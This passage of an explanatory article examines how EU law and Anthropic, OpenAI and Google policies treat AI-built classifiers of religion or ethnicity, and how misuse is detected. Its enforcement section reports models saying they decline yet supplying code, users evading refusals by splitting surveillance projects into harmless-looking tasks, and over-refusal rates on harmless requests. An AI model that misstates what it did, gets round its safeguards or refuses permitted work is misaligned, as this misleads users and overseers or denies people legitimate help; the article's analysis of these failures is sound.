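The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. Systems built solely for scientific research are also exempt. If researchers in the EU had carried out the 2018 study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students, the ban wouldn't have applied, though the GDPR would have. The general exemption for testing doesn't cover trials in real-world conditions. In an example from the European Commission, a city that wants to test face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must follow the Act's rules.

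These exclusions matter for AI coding assistants, because most of their help comes during development. A student who asks for a script to train a religion classifier on faces hasn't yet done anything that Article 5(1)(g) prohibits, and may never do so.

Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also outside the Act, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. An intelligence service could therefore use a face-based religion detector without breaking the ban. The Court of Justice includes the prevention of terrorism in its definition of national security, and the Xinjiang government also cites terrorism to justify its surveillance. But the Act still covers ordinary police work, even when it aims to protect public security. A company that sells one product to both police and an intelligence service must also comply with the Act.

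### Using sensitive data to test for bias

The AI Act originally gave only the providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which since 27 July 2026 has extended that basis to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The moderator in the opening example could now rely on Article 4a to check whether her filter treats Muslim women unfairly.

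The Commission had also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter version, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored it, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The European Parliament and Council attached several conditions. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It has to secure the sensitive data, restrict and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed the data. If a bank wants to know whether its app rejects women in headscarves, asking for their religion might not meet the first condition, because labels for the headscarves would be enough.

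The condition about other parties could also prevent the bank from uploading its customers' labelled faces to an outside AI company. The bank could still ask a model to write the analysis code and then run that code itself.

### Who is responsible when a model writes the code

The Act's duties fall on people and organisations, so a model can't be fined. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a company asks a chatbot for training code and sells the resulting religion detector, that company is the provider, and the security firm that buys and runs the detector is the deployer. The chatbot's maker has supplied a general tool, and the article does not ban writing code in itself.

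The maker still has some responsibility. The European Commission expects companies not to release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a banned way. It also expects them to build in feasible, proportionate safeguards and to exclude banned uses in their terms. Some model providers' terms do this in wording close to the Act's. But for bans that depend on a specific purpose, including this one, the Commission accepts that a company may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions. The company should act if it learns that a particular customer is breaking them, but it shouldn't monitor all its customers' activities.

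A model's maker faces more legal risk when the model itself does the classifying. If a customer uploads photographs of passers-by and asks which look Muslim, and the model answers from their faces, the customer is probably using an AI system in a way the law prohibits. The maker can see the request and could have trained the model to refuse it.

The EU's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced the start of that ban in December 2026. The ban also covers general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council mention refusal training as one possible safeguard. Article 5(1)(g) contains no comparable duty to have safeguards, so EU law doesn't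 clearly require a model to refuse to write a face-based religion classifier, let alone a headscarf detector.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €70 million. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine these makers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover since 2 August 2026.

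National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, and anyone who believes a company has broken it can complain to them. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A complaint about a large AI company's chatbot would therefore usually go to the AI Office, while a complaint about a small French vendor would go to a French authority.

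The fines may be less likely to deter public authorities such as police forces, the most important buyers, than other buyers. Each country decides whether, and by how much, its public authorities can be fined, so a police force might face no financial penalty. Denmark also has an opt-out that lets it decline to apply the ban fully to law enforcement.

Enforcement has only just begun. In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries. No prominent case seems to have tested the ban on biometric categorisation, so vendors of ethnicity detectors still have only the Commission's draft for judging whether their product is legal.

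## Where model providers draw the line

Anthropic's terms repeat the EU's ban on inferring race or religion from people's bodies almost word for word, and apply it to customers in every country. OpenAI's wording is broader and vaguer, and Google has no specific rule. These rules cover what customers may do, but whether a model will write a headscarf detector depends mostly on how its maker trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the behaviour they want from their models in separate documents.

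### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its models "as part of any biometric categorization system" that infers traits on a fixed list. The list, which matches the one in the EU's AI Act, includes race, religion and trade union membership but not ethnic origin. A company selling a Uyghur detector could therefore argue to Anthropic, as it could to a European regulator, that the ban doesn't cover ethnicity. The argument would probably fail with Anthropic, because a separate rule against discrimination mentions ethnicity and caste as well as race and religion.

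Other rules matter more for street cameras. Customers may not track people without their consent by monitoring their movements or biometrics, live or in recorded footage. They may not use the models to decide whom the police should investigate or arrest. They also may not build or improve the surveillance capabilities of tools designed for such purposes, which is the rule most likely to apply to a programmer who only wants help with code.

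Anthropic makes exceptions for content moderation, aggregated or anonymised analysis, journalism and a few other activities, but only if customers don't use them for the forbidden purposes. That condition makes the exceptions narrower than they look. Suppose a researcher has Claude guess the race of 10,000 people from their faces and publishes only the totals. This is aggregated analysis, but it relies on the categorisation that Anthropic forbids, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the exception or the ban applies.

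Anthropic also adopted the EU's ban without the ban's exemption for labelling datasets. A bias audit that relies on guessed racial labels could therefore be legal in Germany but still break Anthropic's terms.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, "personal traits, or biometric data", and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. The policies have no fixed list of attributes, so the difference between race and ethnicity doesn't matter. The rule also isn't limited to biometric data. Software that concludes from a headscarf that a woman is Muslim infers a sensitive attribute, though the EU's ban doesn't cover such software.

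Taken literally, the rule would also stop a teacher from sorting pupils into reading groups. OpenAI presumably means something narrower, since its other examples are social scoring and profiling, but it doesn't explain how much narrower. It makes no general exception for accessibility, content moderation or bias research, but it may approve particular partners and uses case by case. A large charity could apply for approval, but a student researching bias probably wouldn't.

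The rule is older than the November update. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* contains the same wording on biometric data and sensitive attributes.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much more general. Customers may not generate content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, or violate people's rights, for example by using biometrics without "legally-required consent". The biometrics rule therefore depends on local law, and forbids a good deal in Germany but perhaps very little in a country without a biometric privacy law.

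Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A museum or a bias researcher would easily qualify, and a police force would no doubt argue that it does too.

### Rules on labelling

Anthropic also forbids customers to train an AI model on its models' outputs without permission, a restriction that has little to do with privacy. Suppose the moderator from the opening example asks one of these models to label 5,000 memes so that she can train a small filter to protect Muslim women. On a plain reading, she would need permission, as she would for a filter on any other subject.

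OpenAI has a narrower rule. Customers may not use its models to produce labels or other training material for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own models or services. A headscarf detector is unlikely to count as a replacement for ChatGPT. A filter for hateful content comes a little closer to breaking the rule, because OpenAI offers its own moderation tools to developers.

OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. But these rules distinguish poorly between good and bad classifiers. Anthropic's rule applies equally to the moderator and the security firm, and OpenAI's would be more likely to restrict the moderator than the firm.

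### What OpenAI trained its models to refuse

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, it distinguished questions about a person's sensitive traits, such as "What race is this man?", from requests for ungrounded inferences, such as "Who is more dangerous?" OpenAI called an inference ungrounded if the picture and the user's text didn't support it. Testers could often bring out stereotypes in early versions by asking the model to choose between several options and explain its choice. When a tester asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, its advice concentrated on her weight.

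OpenAI made the released model refuse ungrounded inferences about people and most questions about sensitive traits. It described its refusals of ungrounded inferences as conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk settings.

The next year, OpenAI began to treat the two kinds of question differently. According to its August 2024 safety report, GPT-4o, which accepted spoken input, was supposed to refuse ungrounded inferences about a speaker, such as how intelligent they are, but to give cautious answers about traits that a voice can plausibly reveal. OpenAI classed inferences about race and religious beliefs as ungrounded, but allowed cautious answers about accent and nationality. If a user asked about an accent, for example, GPT-4o could reply that the speaker sounded British.

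OpenAI wrote those rules for audio. If they were applied to pictures, a model could describe a man's turban but would decline to name his religion, which roughly matches the difference between marker detection and group inference. For most of the blind people Bennett and colleagues interviewed, that would work better than the broad refusals of 2023.

But evidence for an inference is a poor guide to whether the inference is safe. In a country where nearly every woman in a headscarf is Muslim, it is reasonable to conclude that a woman wearing one is probably Muslim. A police alert based on that conclusion would be more dangerous there than in India, where the conclusion would usually be wrong.

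### OpenAI's instructions to its models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes this document from OpenAI's usage policies, which describe what people may do with the models. One reason for detailed guidance is that a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or what will happen to its answer.

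In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, which it listed alongside genocide and torture. It also promised not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion". A nationwide Uyghur alarm would violate both promises. However, they appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model.

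OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the promises unchanged. The new version rests on five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

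OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, which could help with requests for classifiers. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A model needs more guidance on a request for software that counts people wearing headscarves than on a request for an alarm that detects Uyghurs, which is easy to refuse.

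Several of the detailed instructions in the 2025 version favour helping. If a request is ambiguous, the model should assume that the user means well. It should never ask about a user's intentions, such as what a headscarf detector is for, in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI also lets the model classify sensitive material that users supply, and mentions content moderation and annotation as legitimate reasons. The model's answer should contain only what is in that material. It can clearly say that a picture contains a headscarf, but saying that the woman wearing it is Muslim arguably adds something.

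A user's stated bad purpose can be a reason to refuse even trivial help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the calculation if the user seems curious, but refuse if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. The formula is in school textbooks, so refusing prevents almost nothing. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. This is close to the idea of complicity behind Moreau's campaign against research on Uyghur faces.

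By the same reasoning, a model should fix a memory error in a headscarf detector for a stranger, but refuse to fix it for someone who wants to round up Muslims. The instruction covers only "illicit" behaviour, which leaves a gap when a government makes persecution legal. The model would then have to rely on OpenAI's promise never to facilitate persecution.

OpenAI doesn't expect its models to catch every breach of its usage policies. Many breaches depend on what people later do with an answer, and OpenAI deals with those mainly outside the model. So a model may help a customer with something the policies forbid. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation in real use.

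### How Claude's constitution differs

Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, relies much less on rules. It lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and leaves nearly everything else to Claude's judgment. Headscarf detectors aren't on the list, so Claude has to weigh each request for one.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October update widened the difference. For someone who wants a classifier, the main practical difference is how the model can handle doubt. A Claude model could ask what the classifier is for and consider the answer when deciding, while an OpenAI model, if it followed the 2025 instruction, would have to decide from what the user had already written.

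Users can lie in reply. Relying on judgment also makes a model less predictable. A programmer can't learn from the constitution whether Claude will help, and two versions of Claude might answer differently.

### Six requests

The table shows how the three companies' usage policies apply to six requests. "Probably" means the answer depends on how the company would interpret a vague term.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
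|---|---|---|---|
| Tag religious symbols in paintings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Describe a stranger's clothes to a blind user | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Find which group a hateful meme attacks | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Compare error rates by self-reported ethnicity | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed with any consent the law requires |
| Count headscarves among shoppers | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
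| Send an alert when a camera sees a Uyghur | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless Google makes an exception |

The museum has the easiest case. None of the policies forbids searching paintings for Saint Catherine's wheel, because a painted saint has no privacy or biometric data to protect. But OpenAI would forbid sorting colonial portraits by the sitters' apparent ethnicity, because that infers a sensitive attribute. Google might allow the sorting as documentary work.

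A model can describe a stranger's green headscarf to a blind user without concluding anything about her religion. If the user then asks whether she is Muslim, or whether a shopkeeper is Korean, OpenAI's rule seems to forbid an answer, and it makes no exception for blind people. Yet Be My AI evidently told one user that her friend was East Asian. Either the model departed from the rule or OpenAI allowed the app more than it allows other customers. The second is possible because OpenAI had planned special arrangements for describing people in the app.

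Anthropic's rule is more lenient on that shopkeeper question, since one answer to one person is hardly a "categorization system", though an app designed to announce the religion of everyone in view would be. Anthropic also makes an exception for consumer apps whose users have opted in, but it fits badly here because only the blind user has opted in, not the stranger.

For memes, Anthropic explicitly mentions content moderation. OpenAI's usage policies don't, but a meme classifier labels a message rather than an individual, and the Model Spec treats moderation as a good reason to classify material. The contest-winning system that ran a race classifier on every face in a meme would be harder to justify under OpenAI's rule. The customer also matters, because Anthropic forbids anyone to use its models to find content for a government to censor. The moderator's request could therefore be forbidden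 if it came from a ministry.

An audit that uses self-reported ethnicity doesn't require inferring anyone's ethnicity. OpenAI can hardly intend its ban on classifying people by "personal traits" to cover such an audit. The ban could in theory apply because the auditor sorts people into groups, but that reading would make it impossible to use OpenAI's models to look for discrimination. If the auditor has no labels and wants the model to guess ethnicity from faces, the request falls directly under the ban.

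Suppose a shop wants to know how many of its customers wear headscarves. Anthropic's exception for aggregated analysis probably covers the count, provided the shop doesn't use it to discriminate. OpenAI has no such exception. The software has to sort each shopper into one of two categories before it can count them, and a shop that treats the total as the number of its Muslim customers comes close to inferring a sensitive attribute. Under Google's rule, the answer depends on whether counting people at the door is "monitoring" them. Few people would call a routine visitor count monitoring, but they might feel differently about a count of Muslims.

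Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid the Uyghur alarm. It breaks Anthropic's rules on surveillance and discrimination even if "race" doesn't include ethnicity. It also breaks OpenAI's rule on sensitive attributes and Google's rule on tracking people without their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers, but OpenAI's promise about persecution covers every use of its models.

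If the security firm asked for an alert about headscarves instead, in the EU it could point out that a scarf isn't biometric data. That would get it past Anthropic's rule on categorisation, but probably not past the rules on tracking and discrimination, which don't depend on how the software recognises its target.

### Code for a classifier that runs on its own

In most of these examples, the provider's model processes the pictures. A programmer can also ask the model for a script, use it to train a classifier and run that classifier on their own server. In that case, the provider's model never processes the pictures, and it is much less clear which rules apply.

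Anthropic forbids customers to "build or support" systems that recognise emotions. Two items later in the same list, it forbids them to use models "as part of" a system that categorises people by race or religion. A programmer could argue that Claude isn't part of a system merely because it wrote some of the code. The difference in wording helps that argument, since only the emotion rule mentions building.

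The separate ban on building surveillance tools closes most of this gap. It clearly covers a script for a Uyghur alarm. It may not cover a dating site that secretly infers its members' religion from their profile photographs, because the site isn't tracking anyone. That depends on whether Anthropic counts the inference itself as surveillance.

OpenAI forbids customers to use its services "for" classifying individuals by sensitive attributes, and separately allows software development. The ban makes more sense if "for" refers to the customer's purpose, which would include having the model write a program that does the classifying. If the ban covered only classification by the model itself, anyone could get around OpenAI's privacy rules by asking for code instead of an answer.

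The new Model Spec offers some support for the stricter reading. Mowshowitz reports that it instructs the model not to get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. The instruction is probably meant for AI agents that hand a forbidden task to another program. But a model does something rather similar if it declines to pick out the Uyghurs in a set of photographs and then writes software to do it.

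Google bans generating "content" that tracks people. Its rule against malware uses the same word, so "content" evidently includes code. But the policy has no rule about inferring religion or ethnicity, so it doesn't clearly cover a classifier that sorts a folder of portraits.

The policies' wording is least helpful for the most common requests. A script that trains a detector on a folder called "headscarf" doesn't identify or track anyone, and none of the three policies mentions clothing. The programmer might break a rule later, depending on how he uses the detector, but whether he gets the script when he asks for it depends only on the model's training.

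Anthropic could make its position clearer by adapting its rule on deceptive campaigns, which forbids customers to build, improve, contribute to or market the tools behind them. Similar wording for biometric categorisation would cover both the training script and the security firm's sales proposal. Anthropic would then need to add an exception for bias audits, so that researchers could still build the classifiers that some audits use.

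### What partial help could look like

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example that is useful for the unclear cases. A user asks for an advertisement for a fun, active flatmate in Brooklyn that includes the words "no white people". OpenAI wants its models to write the advertisement but leave out the racial exclusion. The user still gets what he legitimately needs, and the model doesn't have to judge his character.

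A model could treat the headscarf counter in much the same way, starting with a classifier that detects the scarf and not the woman. The programmer can blur every face in the training pictures before anyone labels them, which keeps the classifier from learning to associate headscarves with particular kinds of faces. The classifier then draws a box around each scarf, and the program keeps no picture of the wearer.

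A shopper who is in view for four seconds appears in 60 frames of a video that runs at 15 frames a second, so the program has to follow each scarf briefly to avoid counting it 60 times. It can do this without recognising anybody. The programmer draws an imaginary line across the entrance, and the program adds one to the total whenever a scarf crosses the line on the way in, then discards its tracking data for that scarf. The program counts a woman twice if she comes back after lunch, but the total is still accurate enough for a shop.

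The total also has to be large enough to hide individuals. Suppose 900 people visit the shop in a day and 40 of them wear headscarves. A daily total of 40 reveals nothing about any one of them. But if only 12 people come in between 8 and 9 a.m. and one wears a headscarf, the staff may be able to work out who it was from an hourly total of 1. The model can write the program to report only daily totals and withhold any below, say, ten.

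Precise times create another risk. The shop's till records when each customer pays by card, and the card payment can reveal a name. If the counter stored the minute at which each person wearing a scarf came in, someone could compare the two lists and work out which named customers probably wear one. The model should decline to write code for that comparison, and it should leave exact times out of the counter because the shop could write that code itself.

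Because these limits leave the shop with no stored pictures, it can't go back and check the detector's mistakes. An employee could count by hand at the door for an hour and compare the total with the detector's, which would reveal a large error but not a small one. If the shop only wants to know whether to sell headscarves, it could skip the camera and see whether a few on a shelf sell.

The model can help the auditor who has no ethnicity labels by drafting a short form for customers to report their ethnicity and writing code to compare error rates between groups. If few customers respond, the audit by ethnicity may fail, but the bank could still learn that its app rejects women whose scarves cast a shadow on their faces.

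If a blind user asks whether a man is Muslim, the model can describe his cap and say who usually wears one. If she asks whether a stranger is Korean, the model may only be able to describe the person and say that appearance isn't enough to tell.

Even a partial version of a Uyghur alarm is unacceptable, because its purpose is to single out members of one group. The model can still help with any legitimate problem behind the request. If the security firm's client is worried about burglary, an alert for anyone who enters after closing time would serve the client better than an alert for headscarves.

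A user's response to an offer of partial help can also show what the user wants, without the model having to ask about intentions. A shop that only wants a count has little reason to reject a tool that produces a daily total. If it insists on face pictures and exact times, it has shown that it wants more than a count.

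## Whether the policies can be enforced

AI companies can enforce their rules mainly through model refusals, account bans, and limits in large customers' contracts. None of these stops a company that builds classifiers without AI companies' models, so the United States has also used sanctions and export controls against the makers of finished systems.

### Refusal by the model

Between March and May 2026, Hussain put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). The requests included planning camera networks and biometric checkpoints, profiling individuals, and writing face recognition code. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. Hussain warns that this rate applies to the chosen requests, not to ChatGPT in general. Some requests, such as one for a face recognition system for several cameras, could have been ordinary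 engineering jobs, so not all 33 answers were necessarily mistakes.

Hussain also read every answer in full and found that ChatGPT sometimes said it was declining, then supplied instructions or working code anyway with a short ethical caveat. A count of refusals would miss this problem. When ChatGPT did help, it rarely suggested a version that better protected people's privacy. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes models will offer partial help, though Hussain had asked for one-paragraph answers, which left little room for suggestions.

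Models seem to refuse alarming requests more reliably than they refuse to help with alarming projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two units, linked to Iranian paramilitary and security agencies, that used Claude to work on a shared surveillance system. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software.

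A China-based operation had a similar experience when it tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to invent false identities in bulk, but it translated the operation's messages to possible informants and helped identify people who were short of money or separated from their families. The operation was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because the Chinese authorities could pressure those relatives.

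Determined users can also get around refusals. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on suppressing dissent but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

Even without trickery, a user can claim a good purpose. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models to state their own policies. Under its stated policy, GPT-4.1 refuses surveillance requests by default but may give more technical detail to someone with a professional security, legal or academic purpose. A police contractor can claim such a purpose as easily as a researcher can. OpenAI's o4-mini wouldn't describe its policy on 13 of 45 topics.

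Models also refuse people they should help, and adding an image can make this worse. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that anyone can download on 1,319 harmless requests, first as text and then with a blank image attached.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% |
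| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% |

The blank image also made the models refuse more of the harmful requests. Gemma's refusal rate for these rose from 76.9% to 92.5%. But a blank image contains no information about what the user wants, so the models had become more cautious without getting better at telling good requests from bad ones. Extra text can also cause needless refusals, as Gemma refused 29.6% of the harmless requests when the researchers padded them with it.

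If larger models behave in the same way, this caution affects the wrong people. Blind users have to send a photograph and moderators have to send the meme, but a programmer who wants code for a street camera can avoid the caution by describing the job in words.

Refusals can also vary from one attempt to the next. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked image models to change the identity of people in photographs. GPT sometimes refused a request and sometimes carried out the same one. It refused changes to Asian and Hispanic identities more often than changes to Black or white ones. A bias auditor could therefore end up with more test pictures of some groups than of others, for reasons unrelated to the audit.

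No one seems to have published how often AI models refuse requests to build classifiers of religion or ethnicity. The tests above suggest that the rate would depend heavily on the wording, whether the user attached a picture, and how much of the project the user described.

### Why a project in parts is hard to recognise

Programmers rarely ask for a whole system at once. To build its headscarf alert, the security firm from the opening example needs code to read video, a detector, storage for the results, and a way to notify a guard. A system that detects blocked exits in a car park needs the same parts. The firm's system differs in what the detector looks for and who receives the message, and a programmer can set both without help.

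A human engineer at the firm would probably work out the purpose after a few weeks from meetings, invoices and the client's name, but a model usually has only the current conversation. Each part of the system is harmless on its own, and the model never has to approve the assembled system.

Good programmers routinely split work into small tasks, which makes code easier to test and lets several people work at once. Splitting the work therefore isn't suspicious in itself, and a model that treated small, unexplained tasks as a warning sign would flag nearly everyone who writes software.

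Anthropic describes someone in Iran who used free accounts to build phishing pages and spying software aimed at people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into web development tasks that each looked harmless. The parts of a headscarf detector should be even harder to recognise as harmful, because the detector does nothing recognisably dishonest, whereas a phishing page might imitate a login screen.

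A company can look for the pattern across a whole account, which no single conversation reveals.

### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring works best when users say what they are doing. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities about travel by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal didn't define.

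The user asked ChatGPT for a proposal, not for the tool itself, so OpenAI couldn't establish what technology the user had in mind or whether any Chinese authority has used such a system. Because the plan didn't involve pictures, a rule about image classifiers would have missed it. It falls easily under a rule about persecution or tracking.

OpenAI could see even less of a case from February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that searched social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. In the pitches, the group claimed that the tool's findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. Members also used ChatGPT to read and translate screenshots, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests.

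The monitoring tool apparently didn't use OpenAI's models. Its code most often referred to a small version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI could ban the people who were improving the code, but it couldn't see where the code was running or switch it off.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a response between full help and refusal. A user whose requests resembled those of Chinese public security staff asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but offered no ideas for collecting it. This general advice on databases probably helped the user little. Still, helping with storage but not collection would be a poor rule for classifiers, because storing a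 record of who passed a camera makes detection useful for tracking people.

In the most serious recent case, Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, had used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change phones and match them against the national biometric registry. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the subscriber's request, the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number didn't require one.

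Anthropic banned the consultant, but by then the intelligence service was running the platform on its own computers with models it controlled, so the ban removed only the consultant's engineering help. Anthropic acted earlier against a commercial surveillance system that sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf into groups such as "clerical", "military" and "diaspora". It banned that account while the project was still a pilot and found no sign that the later stages had reached real targets.

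Several of the cases involve religion, though most of these did not use image software. One China-based operation used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. It collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of places of worship, and noted anything that might serve as leverage. The operators already knew each person's religion, so they did not need a classifier.

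The Iranian units' shared system is closer to the population registries of the last century. Each person's file listed their national identity number, criminal record, social media accounts and beliefs. One of the organisations involved claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. A separate Iranian account used Claude to design parts of a surveillance platform that read number plates and intercepted phone identifiers.

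### Telling bad accounts from good ones

A company's search for people who build Uyghur alarms produces false positives by the same arithmetic as the alarms themselves. Suppose a million accounts work on image software in a given month, and 100 of them are building systems to track a minority. If automatic monitoring flags 80% of those 100 accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 80 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 7% of the flagged accounts deserve a ban, so someone has to investigate each account before banning it.

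Investigators can use other clues. The accounts in the Peer Review case wrote in Chinese and were active during business hours in mainland China, and one user in Anthropic's religious affairs case disclosed that they worked as an information security officer for the Chinese state. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict where people may use their services. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so a police officer there breaks its rules by using its services at all, whatever the request.

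Clues like these would do little to help the companies detect a landlord in Ohio who wanted to know which visitors to his building wore turbans. He would be in a permitted country, and his account would look like those of thousands of other people with doorbell cameras. The published cases probably reflect what investigators know how to look for more than who misuses the models most. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as notable examples rather than typical misuse. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the misuse they catch.

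Bans also affect people who broke no rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. In the same period the company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a count that surely misses some wrongly banned people who didn't appeal. The figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many surveillance bans were wrong.

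Closer monitoring would catch more misuse, but the company would have to examine more of its customers' private work. A blind person who photographs her family, or a charity that handles abuse aimed at its own members, has good reason to dislike that. Keeping long files on everyone who mentions minorities would also conflict with the aim of protecting them from surveillance. Anthropic's policy at least allows milder measures than a ban, such as a warning or a usage limit.

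### Government customers

A government that wants to use these models openly can ask for different terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to suit certain government customers' public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use, and can exempt some partners from some of its rules. Even these partners may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to escape legal oversight.

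Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

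Limiting use to "any lawful purpose" would give a religious or ethnic minority weak protection. The US Census Bureau broke no law when it handed over Japanese Americans' names in 1943. Iran's searches for women with uncovered hair enforce Iranian law. A company's own restriction can survive a change in the law, but only if the company is prepared to lose the customer, as Anthropic apparently was.

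The limits both companies defended are also narrower than they may sound. "Domestic" surveillance doesn't include people in other countries, so the wording alone wouldn't stop an American agency from using a model to sort people by religion in a foreign city. "Mass" surveillance might not include one camera outside a mosque. Other terms in the contracts could cover those cases, but outsiders haven't read them and so can't rely on them.

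With a contract, unlike a ban, the company knows who the customer is and has agreed in advance what the model is for, so it doesn't have to guess from fragments of code. But compliance is hard to check. A security agency has good reason to keep its work secret, and the company may learn of a breach only from a journalist or an agency employee.

### What people can use instead

For some classifiers, free tools have removed most of the labour that Healy described in 2021. The FairFace model can predict broad racial categories and SAM 3 can find a named object, both without anyone having to approve the request.

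FairFace's seven categories don't include small ethnic groups such as Uyghurs, so a private company that wanted to detect Uyghurs would still need labelled Uyghur faces. Healy's estimate of thousands of hours may still be roughly right for such a company, but it matters much less for the Chinese police, who hold identity photographs with each person's ethnicity on record.

Police in China also seem to be trying the free tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. According to one report, teams in the user's province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in pictures. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

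OpenAI got an unusually clear view of what the same user did after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal delayed the operation by two weeks at most. It reportedly had 300 people working on such campaigns in that one province, enough to proceed without a chatbot.

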